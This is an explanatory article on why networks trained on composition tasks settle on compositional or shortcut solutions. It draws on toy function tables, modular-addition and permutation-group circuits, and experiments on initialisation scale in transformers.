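# Compositional and shortcut solutions: why networks trained on composition tasks learn one solution rather than another

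## How can a composition task have more than one correct solution?

In a composition task, the answer comes from applying two or more operations in sequence, as in g(f(x)), where f acts on x and g then acts on the result. Examples include doubling a number and then adding 3, or sorting the letters of a word and then replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Researchers use such tasks to study neural networks, programs that compute their outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. A network can often match the answers to a composition task in more than one way. It can learn each operation and combine them, or it can learn some other rule, or a long list of stored answers, that gives the same results on all the training examples.

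The single operations that a task combines are its primitives. The idea that a new whole should follow from familiar parts comes from linguistics, where the principle of compositionality holds that the meaning of an expression depends on its parts and on how syntax combines them (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*). For example, a network trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should be able to handle the command "jump twice and turn left" (*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, 2026). Researchers test this ability with held-out combinations, which are combinations of known primitives that they keep out of training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) does this with sequences of functions. In its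 smallest case, a network trains on sorting a string and then shifting its letters, and is tested on shifting first and then sorting.

### A table with one cell missing

The two primitives "add 3" and "double" form four ordered pairs: "add 3, then add 3" (11), "add 3, then double" (16), "double, then add 3" (13) and "double, then double" (20). The numbers in brackets are the results for x = 5. Suppose a network trains on many values of x for every pair except "double, then add 3".

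| First operation | Then add 3 | Then double |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | x + 6 (11) | 2x + 6 (16) |
| Double | held out | 4x (20) |

A compositional solution represents each primitive separately and combines them, so it fills the missing cell with 2x + 3, which is 13 for x = 5. A swap solution uses the same mapping for a pair of operations in either order, so it fills the cell with the reversed pair's mapping, 2x + 6, which is 16. The three seen cells are consistent with the swap rule, because two pair an operation with itself and the third is the reverse of the missing cell. A pair lookup stores a separate mapping for each combination. It has mappings only for the three seen cells, so its output for the missing one could be anything.

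All three rules give the right answer on every seen cell. The swap solution and the pair lookup are shortcut solutions, meaning learned solutions that give right answers on the training distribution without carrying out the composition.

A pair lookup has to store more answers as the number of primitives grows. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) uses eight primitives, each a fixed random rearrangement of 16 symbols, and trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs. A pair lookup for this task needs 45 × 16 = 720 stored answers, while a compositional solution needs only 8 × 16 = 128 and a way to chain them, and small networks have room for either.

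The toy table can distinguish the compositional rule from the swap rule only because its operations give different results in different orders. If the operations were both additions, the swap rule would always be right. The four operations in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) are +5, +1, −2 and −8, and the last two take x to x − 10 in either order. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the same operations in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, where they call the swap solution the "symmetric solution". They separate the two rules by deliberately assigning a wrong answer to one pair seen in training. Pruthi and colleagues note that sorting and shifting commute for many strings. For example, "cab" becomes "bcd" in either order. But the shift turns z into a, so "za" becomes "ba" if the sort comes first and "ab" if the shift does.

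The missing cell must be 13 if we assume that the answers come from chaining two operations, each of which multiplies by a constant and adds a constant. Under this assumption, an operation that adds 6 when applied twice must be "add 3". One that multiplies by 4 when applied twice must multiply by 2 or by −2, and the mixed cell rules out −2. Without the assumption, the three known cells don't determine the fourth. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Exactness at Inference* that what the training data determine is relative to a class of hypotheses.

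Researchers disagree about how much the training data must include for a test to be fair. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a fair training set should give a simple learner, essentially a recursive lookup table, every pairing of an intermediate function with its possible arguments. Moisio and colleagues find this too strict, and note that the 2019 paper presents the condition sometimes as sufficient and sometimes as necessary. For the toy table, it seems fair to call 13 the intended answer, since the designer knows the primitives, but a network that outputs 16 is still consistent with all of its training data.

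### Solutions that agree on every input

The word "symmetric" also has a different meaning in this field. For Zhang and colleagues it describes a rule about the order of operations, and that rule can be wrong on the missing cell. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the network's performance the same. In the strictest form, the output stays the same for every possible input. For example, hidden units are the small computing elements between a network's input and output. If two units in the same row are swapped, along with the weights into and out of each, the list of weights changes but the function does not. A row of h units allows h! such orderings. Many networks also permit rescaling. With the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, doubling the incoming weights and halving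 the outgoing ones does not change the output.

These changes only relabel or rescale the same calculation. Two networks can also give the same output for every input but calculate it differently. For the cell "add 3, then double", one network might compute x + 3 and double it, while another might double x and add 6. Both output 2x + 6, but only the first computes the intermediate value x + 3.

Networks trained on the same task can reach different correct solutions. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of chosen units with their activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input. The smallest group of units that carried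 the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

In the toy table, a held-out combination can distinguish composing from swapping, but it cannot show whether a network computed 2(x + 3) or 2x + 6, because the two are equal for every x. Telling such solutions apart requires looking inside the network, and even that may not be enough. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to search completely and found that several circuits (parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation) could reproduce the same behaviour.

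### Why the training data do not settle the choice

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the known answers. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Two solutions that fit the training examples equally well have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe this in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* as a textbook case of underdetermination, in which several models fit the data perfectly but disagree about unseen data, so something in the learning algorithm has to select one.

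When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of factors other than the training data that favour some solutions over others. Part of this bias is a restriction, because a given architecture can express only some functions. The rest is a preference among those functions.

A model with two weights can show how training favors one solution over another. Its output is w₁a + w₂b, and its only training example is a = 1, b = 1, with the correct answer 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount here, so the difference between them stays fixed. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts from (4, 0) ends at (3, −1). For the new input a = 1, b = 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. Both models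 had the same data, training procedure and final loss, so their outputs differ only because of their starting weights.

Adding weight decay, a training penalty that continually shrinks the weights, also shrinks the difference between the two weights, so both runs end close to (1, 1). The preference for small weights comes from this penalty rather than from the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues warn against calling the small-weight solution the simple one and expecting it to do better on new inputs for that reason. Classical learning theory proves a link between good generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, but they know of no comparable theorem for individual models. A preference for small weights will favour composition only if composing fits the data with smaller weights than the alternatives in that architecture, and experiments have to establish whether it does.

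### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, such as a number followed by two symbols that name operations. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the other weights.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence. For every position, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys at the positions available to it, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A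 small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the result goes to the next layer. Because layers run in order, a deeper network can use earlier layers to finish one operation before it begins another, although the design doesn't force it to.

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and their typical size is called the initialisation scale. Papers often write this scale with the symbol γ, but a larger γ means larger weights in some papers and smaller weights in others. For a layer with 64 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the typical size of the starting weights in Ali's networks but cuts it to an eighth in those of Zhang and colleagues. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Running the same experiment with several seeds shows how much of a result is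 due to chance.

### Shortcut learning and how tests reveal it

Researchers usually report two scores for a composition experiment. In-distribution accuracy covers new inputs to combinations the network saw in training, such as new values of x in the three filled cells of the table. Out-of-distribution accuracy covers held-out combinations or other changed conditions. A swap solution to the toy table scores 100% in-distribution and 0% out-of-distribution.

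Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) established the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. As a demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the locations and ignored the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues traced a network's inductive bias to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method.

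Their definition requires an observable failure. For composition tasks, it is more useful to ask how the network gets its answer, because a swap rule applied to additions never fails, even though it doesn't carry out the composition.

A network can learn a shortcut for two different reasons. Sometimes the shortcut predicts the training data better than the intended rule does, and then every training run should show the same defect. In other cases, many solutions score equally well and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to this second case and found that runs identical except for the random seed could produce models that relied on different shortcuts. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split in networks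 that learned to turn English statements into questions from data that fitted two grammatical rules. With some mixtures of training data, runs that differed only in seed clustered near 0% or near 100% on the sentences that separate the rules, although one set of smaller models clustered around 70% instead.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) also used training data that fit two rules. The study trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, which is not a composition task but has the same form of ambiguity. A model could classify every training string correctly by accepting strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by accepting only those whose brackets also nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but do not nest,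 most models followed one rule or the other, and a small group judged by the first bracket alone.

Depth and weight decay influenced the outcome most, though the seed also had an effect. None of the one-layer models learned nesting, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule. Weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting and three-layer models more likely to learn counting.

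## What decides between solutions that agree on every input?

A network that computes 2(x + 3) and one that computes 2x + 6 differ only in the value that the first step passes to the second. That value is y = x + 3 in the first network and 2x in the second. Because 2x = 2y − 6, the two values carry the same information in different forms.

### Recoding the intermediate value

Any composition task allows this kind of recoding. Let f be the first operation and g the second. Let S be any reversible relabelling of the intermediate values, and let S⁻¹ be the relabelling that reverses it. Then

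g∘f = (g∘S⁻¹)∘(S∘f),

where the operation to the right of each ∘ acts first. The first step now outputs S(f(x)) in place of f(x), and the second step reverses the relabelling before it applies g. S⁻¹ cancels S, so every answer stays the same.

Take a task with three symbols, A, B and C. The operation f turns A into B, B into C and C into A. The operation g swaps A and B and leaves C alone. Let S swap A and C.

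| Input x | Usual code f(x) | Recoded value S(f(x)) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | A |
| B | C | A | C |
| C | A | C | B |

With the usual code, the second step has to turn B into A, C into C and A into B, while with the new code it has to turn B into A, A into C and C into B. Both versions give the right answer on every input. Three symbols allow 3! = 6 codes, and the 16 symbols in Ali's task allow about 21 trillion.

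In one of the six codes, S is the inverse of f, so the first step copies its input and the second step computes the whole composition. This is possible because the task has only one first operation. When a network has to combine several first operations with several second ones, no single code can undo all the first operations. If the network uses the same code after every first operation, it needs only one version of each second operation, g∘S⁻¹, and its solution is still compositional. If the code depends on the first operation, the network needs a separate version of the second step for every pair of operations, which amounts to a pair lookup. Composing therefore requires a shared code, but that code need not resemble f(x), which makes intermediate values harder to find inside a network.

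### What symmetry predicts about random seeds

Suppose a relabelling leaves a task's full list of questions and correct answers unchanged. Suppose too that it does not change how likely any set of starting weights is, how the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) works, or how likely training is to draw any given set of examples. Then for every training run, there is an equally likely run with relabelled starting weights and data that ends in the relabelled solution. Over many seeds, a solution and its relabelled version must therefore appear equally often.

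Let T(w, D) be the weights that training reaches from starting weights w and data D, and let R be the relabelling. The condition on the optimiser is T(Rw, RD) = R·T(w, D). If Rw is distributed like w, and RD like D, then R·T(w, D) has the same distribution as T(w, D).

The argument applies to many runs taken together and can't be used to predict how any one of them will end. In the earlier model with output w₁a + w₂b, training from (4, 0) ended at (3, −1), and training from (0, 4) would end at (−1, 3). Each run reaches a lopsided solution because its starting weights are lopsided, but neither solution is more likely across runs if both weights start from the same distribution.

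If training reaches one of two rival solutions consistently more often over many seeds, at least one of the symmetry assumptions must be false. Many transformers have a causal mask, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so exchanging the two inputs is not a symmetry of the network, even in a task where a + b = b + a. Position embeddings, the numbers that mark a token's place in the sequence, can also break this symmetry if a fixed formula sets them. If they start as random numbers from one distribution, they can favour one solution in a single run but not on average over seeds. The optimiser can break some symmetries too. The widely used optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so exchanging weights doesn't change how it trains the network, but rotating them arbitrarily can.

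The training data can also break a symmetry. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a small network to add pairs of numbers, using three quarters of all the pairs. The network first summed the embeddings of the two numbers, so 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 were the same input. A pair whose reverse was also in the training data therefore counted twice. The network fitted those pairs first, and its accuracy on training pairs without their reverse fell to zero before recovering. If every seed uses the same split, such a preference will persist across all seeds, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for a property of the architecture. Drawing a new split for each seed avoids this problem.

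Or the rivals may not be related by a symmetry at all. They may agree on every input and still need different numbers of neurons or different sizes of weights. Modular addition has examples of both true and apparent ties.

### Why one frequency is as good as another

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way, with 10 + 3 = 1 when p = 12. Modular addition is a simple composition task because each number stands for a turn of the hour hand, and the answer is the single turn with the same effect as the two in sequence.

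A network can solve the task with sines and cosines. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and place each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/p. Write α and β for the angles of the two inputs a and b. Two school identities then give the position of their sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The network scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The correct answer scores 1, and when p is prime, every other answer scores less. The gap can be small. With p = 59 and a single frequency k, the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*,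 proved that the number of frequencies needed for a large gap grows only with the logarithm of p, and the networks they trained followed that trend.

For a prime modulus p, all the frequencies are equivalent under relabelling. If each number n is relabelled as kn modulo p, a wave of frequency k becomes a wave of frequency 1. With p = 7 and k = 3, the numbers 0 to 6 become 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4. No two numbers share a new label, because 7 is prime. Sums also stay correct, because k(a + b) = ka + kb. For instance, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4, which is correct modulo 7. McCracken and colleagues used this kind of relabelling to compare neurons of different frequencies from three types of network, and the relabelled neurons looked alike.

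Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so a modulus of p = 59 has 29 distinct frequencies. If the data and the starting weights are symmetric across the numbers, the symmetry argument predicts that all 29 will appear equally often over many seeds.

In any single run, the starting weights decide between these solutions. *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, a 2024 study, found over many random trials that a frequency was more likely to remain after training if it started with a larger signal or a larger gradient (the direction and size of the first push from training). He, Wang and colleagues worked out how this happens in a single neuron. Any list of p random weights is a sum of waves, so each neuron begins as a mixture of all the frequencies. Each wave has a size and a phase (how far it is shifted along) in the neuron's incoming weights, and another size and phase in its outgoing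 weights. If the incoming phase is φ and the outgoing phase is ψ, the wave's growth rate depends on cos(2φ − ψ), and training gradually shifts the phases until 2φ = ψ. Larger waves also grow faster. A frequency that starts a little larger and better aligned than the rest therefore widens its lead until it dominates the neuron.

The proof covers networks with small starting weights and units that square their input, but ReLU networks in the same study also ended up with one frequency per neuron. In a network of 512 neurons with modulus 23, each of the 11 frequencies appeared in some neurons. Chance therefore decided which frequency each neuron learned, but not which frequencies the network as a whole used. McCracken and colleagues found that giving a one-layer network a trainable embedding, or adding a second layer, cut the number of frequencies from all of them to a handful, though they do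 not know why.

When the modulus isn't prime, some frequencies are no longer equivalent. With a modulus of 66, frequency 11 places all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, such as 0 and 6, at the same point on the circle. Frequency 1 gives each number its own point, so no relabelling can turn it into frequency 11. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on this modulus, and every architecture favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. This is a lasting preference between solutions that all give correct answers, and it is consistent with the symmetry argument because those solutions are not relabellings of each other.

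The same caution applies to multiplication modulo a prime p. Taking discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic, turns multiplication of the nonzero numbers into addition modulo p − 1. When p is greater than 3, p − 1 is even and not prime, so the frequencies are not all equivalent. Relabelling can also hide a pattern from researchers, because a single wave in the logarithms can look like a jumble when the numbers are in their ordinary order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that an earlier study of transformers trained on multiplication reported finding all frequencies and no clear structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the analysis to every finite group in which the order of combining elements makes no difference, since each of these splits into separate modular additions.

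### Three accounts of how networks combine permutations

Permutations are rearrangements of a list, and the order in which you apply them can change the result. S5 is the set of all 120 permutations of five items, and S6 is the set of all 720 for six. Both are groups, meaning that combining any two permutations in the set gives another permutation in the set, and each can be reversed. A network trained on S5 receives two permutations and must output the one that has the same effect as applying both.

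In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve such tasks by multiplying matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for the combined operation ab. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and is largest when c = ab. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

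A group has several basic representations, called irreducible because they don't split into smaller ones, and a network could use any of those that tell the operations apart. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in seed. Most often, a network used two representations. One was usually the sign representation, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The other was usually the standard representation, whose 4 × 4 matrices permute five equidistant points. Some networks used more than two. Three other representations appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared.

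They distinguished weak universality, in which all networks use circuits from one family, from strong universality, in which all networks learn the same circuits. Their results supported only the weak form.

They found that the "standard-sign" representation of S5 appeared less often than the standard representation, although the two are the same size. The standard-sign representation consists of the same 4 × 4 matrices, multiplied by −1 for odd permutations. The symmetry argument doesn't predict equal numbers here, because no relabelling of S5 that preserves composition turns one representation into the other. S6 would allow a sharper test. It has an unusual relabelling that exchanges single swaps with triples of simultaneous swaps and turns its standard representation into a different one of the same size. If the symmetry argument is right, those two should appear equally often.

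Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different explanation. They argued that the neurons track cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of permutations that all send a particular item to a particular place. For example, a neuron might detect whether the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5. The permutation that acts first sends item 1 to some place j, and the other permutation moves whatever is in place k to place 5, so the combined permutation sends item 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. The neuron gives each place a number (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4) and subtracts the number for k from the number for j, which gives zero only if the two places match. The results of 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an item with a place, identify any permutation of five items.

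Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, more than 99% of neurons had inputs that clustered by coset. Stander and colleagues also tested the idea by replacing ReLU with the absolute value in trained S5 networks. A ReLU unit discards negative sums, so it misses about half of the mismatches and needs a second unit with the opposite signs to detect the rest, whereas an absolute-value unit would detect them all. The replacement cut the loss by a factor of several million, which the matrix account doesn't predict. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from the sign representation. They explained the match between the network's scores and the traces by showing that counting shared cosets produces a similar pattern.

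Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, each circuit uses a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. The smallest such set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the standard-sign representation, because odd permutations also flip the vectors' signs. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the standard-sign representation needs 100. This would explain why the standard representation won more often. Set size, unlike matrix size, also correctly ranks all the S5 representations by how often Chughtai and colleagues had found them.

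In their 2025 study, Wu and colleagues tested the explanations more strictly than the earlier papers had. They turned each one into a program that uses a network's weights to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than checking every input. They trained 100 networks on S5. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The program based on the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network.

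Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a program may produce a lower guarantee than the explanation could support. They also found that the kind of experiments Stander's team relied on gave similar results on a network that the coset account could not fit, so those experiments are only limited evidence for the account.

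The new explanation also fails for roughly half of the networks. In many of these, either some pairs of vectors had no neuron, or a vector that should have been the same throughout the circuit varied. The networks with the varying vector also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a worse solution. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore give the same answers even when some have learned worse solutions than others.

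### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition itself. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described transformers that multiply sines and cosines to add the two angles, a method now known as the clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then reported a second method. The pizza algorithm places both numbers on the circle, as the clock does, but then takes the point halfway between them. With w = 2πk/p, that point is

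cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The direction of this point depends on half the sum, so the network still has to double the angle. It can double it without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units can easily build absolute values. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling only by listing the layer's outputs for every input, which did not explain how the layer does it.

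The two methods give different scores to a candidate answer c:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one of the pizza networks, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

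Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from one method to the other by blending ordinary attention with a version that gives every position the same fixed weight. Networks with mostly ordinary attention scored answers as the clock method does, and those with mostly fixed attention scored them as the pizza method does. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to the clock method. Relabelling the numbers cannot remove the extra factor, so the two methods are not symmetric, and an architecture can consistently favour one of them.

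In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods at all. They began by modelling the input to each neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b. Since a + b = b + a, they assumed that the phases of the two waves have the same distribution. Under this model the activity of a group of neurons can form a filled disc, as in the pizza, or a torus (the surface of a ring), but not the circle that the clock requires.

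The trained networks matched this prediction. In hundreds of one-layer networks, the neurons in the supposed clock and pizza architectures had nearly identical patterns of phases. The clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published contained the same disc as the pizza network. The torus appeared only in networks that kept the two inputs apart by placing their embeddings side by side. Since the disc is a projection of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks use one family of representations.

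This is good evidence against the original description of the clock, at least for how the first layer of neurons works. But the outputs still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues measured. The correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs in their pizza network and much less in their clock network.

McCracken and colleagues claim more broadly that all the networks they studied follow one abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the network combines several frequencies to find the number that all the sets share. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They also conjecture that the same idea covers every group, since the coset circuits in permutation networks narrow down the answer in a similar way. However,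 they had not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations. On this account, the starting weights and the architecture determine which frequencies a network uses and how it computes with them.

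## Given an unseen pair of operations, does a transformer compose them or copy the reversed pair?

Composing an unseen pair of operations and copying the answer for the reversed pair can give different results, unlike the rival methods for modular addition. Zhang and colleagues relied on this difference in a 2024 experiment, presented at NeurIPS, that tested transformers on a pair they had seen only in reverse order. Transformers that started with small weights tended to compose the two operations, while those that started with larger weights tended to copy the reversed pair's answer.

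### The anchor-function task

The task comes from a family of artificial problems called anchor functions, which first circulated in early 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Anchor Function* as test material for language model research that needs few resources. An anchor is a token that names an operation, and a key is a token that the operation acts on. In "summation of 1, 16, 17", "summation" is the anchor and the numbers are the keys. Because the researchers write the rule themselves, they can keep training and test data strictly apart, which is difficult with ordinary text.

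The 2024 experiment uses the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 as anchors for the operations +5, +1, −2 and −8. Each input has nine tokens: a key, two anchors directly after it, and six random numbers that don't affect the answer. In the sequence 23, 1, 2, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72, the key is 23 and the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. Anchors never appear alone, so a network has to learn each operation from pairs. The training loss depends only on the output at the last position.

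The four anchors form 16 ordered pairs. The table shows how much each pair changes the key in the training data.

| First anchor | Then 1 (+5) | Then 2 (+1) | Then 3 (−2) | Then 4 (−8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (+5) | +10 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 (+1) | +6 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 (−2) | +3 | −1 | −4 | −6 (true value −10) |
| 4 (−8) | −3 | −7 | held out | −16 |

Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen pairs their true targets, deliberately gave (3,4) the wrong target, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and left (4,3) out of training. Given (4,3) and a key of 50, a network that composes the operations outputs 50 − 8 − 2 = 40, and one that copies the reversed pair outputs 50 − 6 = 44. If (3,4) had kept its true target, both networks would output 40.

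They also needed to check that a network had learned the trained pairs and not just memorised examples. For each position in the sequence, they reserved about one number in seven for testing. Every number therefore appears in training, but some numbers appear as keys in certain positions only in the test.

### How evenly matched are the two rules?

Both rules can fit the training data perfectly. When both orders of a pair are in the table, they have the same value, so a network can ignore order and still get all fifteen trained pairs right. A network that composes gets fourteen right with four operations and has to store (3,4) as an exception. Zhang and colleagues note that (4,3) has no natural target, so they score each network against both x − 10 and x − 6.

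The two rules differ in how much a network has to store. Composing takes five mappings, one for each operation and one for the exception. The swap solution takes ten, because the four anchors form ten pairs if order doesn't matter, and all ten have different values. A pair lookup takes fifteen, one for each trained pair. *Initialization Is Critical to Reasoning Ability of Transformer* (Zhang, 2024), a set of slides on the experiment, links small starting weights to four mappings (not counting the exception), larger ones to ten, and very large ones to fitting everything separately.

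Composing is still the shortest description with the exception included, but it may not be the easiest for a network to learn. The network uses the exception's two operations in many other pairs, and has to override them only when they come in one particular order. Zhang and colleagues found that the exception disrupted the learning of single operations in networks with small starting weights and made training unstable at high learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights).

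Another rule, which has no separate name in the experiment, also fits the data. A network could learn all four operations, compose them for every other pair, and store x − 6 as an exception for 3 and 4 in either order. This also takes five mappings, and it gives 44 for key 50. An output of 44 is therefore evidence that the network ignored the order of this pair, but not that it failed to learn the operations. An output of 40 is more informative because no trained pair subtracts 10, so the network cannot have copied the answer from another pair.

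Composing and swapping fit the training data equally well only because additions commute. With the random permutations in Ali's version of the task, a swap rule would usually fail to fit training data that included both orders of a pair.

### Results across starting weights and depth

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and a range of initialisation scales, and plotted which solution appeared at which settings in a phase diagram. They drew each layer's starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation (1/d)^γ, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and γ = 0.8 gives about 0.008.

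Networks with small starting weights tended to give the compositional answer for (4,3). Those with larger starting weights tended to give the swap answer, in some settings almost 100% of the time. Deep networks with very large starting weights scored below 90% even on the trained pairs, so they had learned neither rule.

This map is harder to interpret because of how the researchers chose which runs to report. For each seed and setting, they trained with nine learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0003. They took the highest accuracy under the compositional rule and, separately, the highest under the swap rule, and averaged each over three seeds. The two numbers for one setting can therefore come from different runs. If a network composed at one learning rate and followed the swap rule at another, both maps would show a high score at that point, although no single run can give both 40 and 44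 for the same input. The maps show which solutions a setting can produce with a favourable learning rate, but not how often it produces them.

Three seeds per setting is also a small sample. If a network had an even chance of composing at some setting, all three seeds would compose one time in eight. The main trend is unlikely to be due to chance, because it holds across neighbouring scales and several depths, but the exact boundary between the two regions is much less certain.

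Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it on the same artificial data, with four runs per setting. Small starting weights again favoured composition, but the change happened within a narrower range of scales. They suggest that this is due to the difference in model size.

Other training choices can also affect which solution a network learns. Zhang and colleagues found that three-layer networks with γ = 0.5 composed more when trained with higher learning rates or stronger weight decay. For this test they treated (3,4) as unseen as well, to avoid the instability that the exception caused. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* reports a similar effect of weight decay in a transformer with large starting weights, based on one run with weight decay and one without. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction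 Training* (2025) used a common default scale for the starting weights, at which the 2024 results would predict a non-compositional solution. The network learned the compositional solution instead when it was trained to predict every next token.

### Two circuits

To find out how the networks reached their answers, Zhang and colleagues compared two-layer networks of each type. They traced the attention weights for an input with key 99 and the pair (4,3).

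In the swap network, the first layer brings the two anchors together at the last position. The second layer then adds the key, and the network produces an answer from the combination. In the compositional network, the first layer carries the key to each anchor's position, where each operation combines with the key separately. The second layer moves both results to the last position and combines them.

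The arithmetic of attention shows why merging the anchors first can erase their order. Let e₃ and e₄ be the embeddings of the two anchors, and let p and q be the position embeddings of the two places they occupy. If the last position gives both places the same attention weight, then apart from a constant factor it receives

W(e₃ + p) + W(e₄ + q) = W(e₄ + p) + W(e₃ + q),

where W is the matrix that produces the values. The left side is the pair (3,4) and the right side is (4,3). The sums are equal, so later layers cannot use this information to tell the two orders apart. Unequal attention weights would preserve some trace of the order.

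The swap network's internal activity fitted this account. Zhang and colleagues plotted, in two dimensions, the network's vectors after the first attention step for 10,000 inputs. Reversed pairs such as (3,4) and (4,3) fell into the same clusters.

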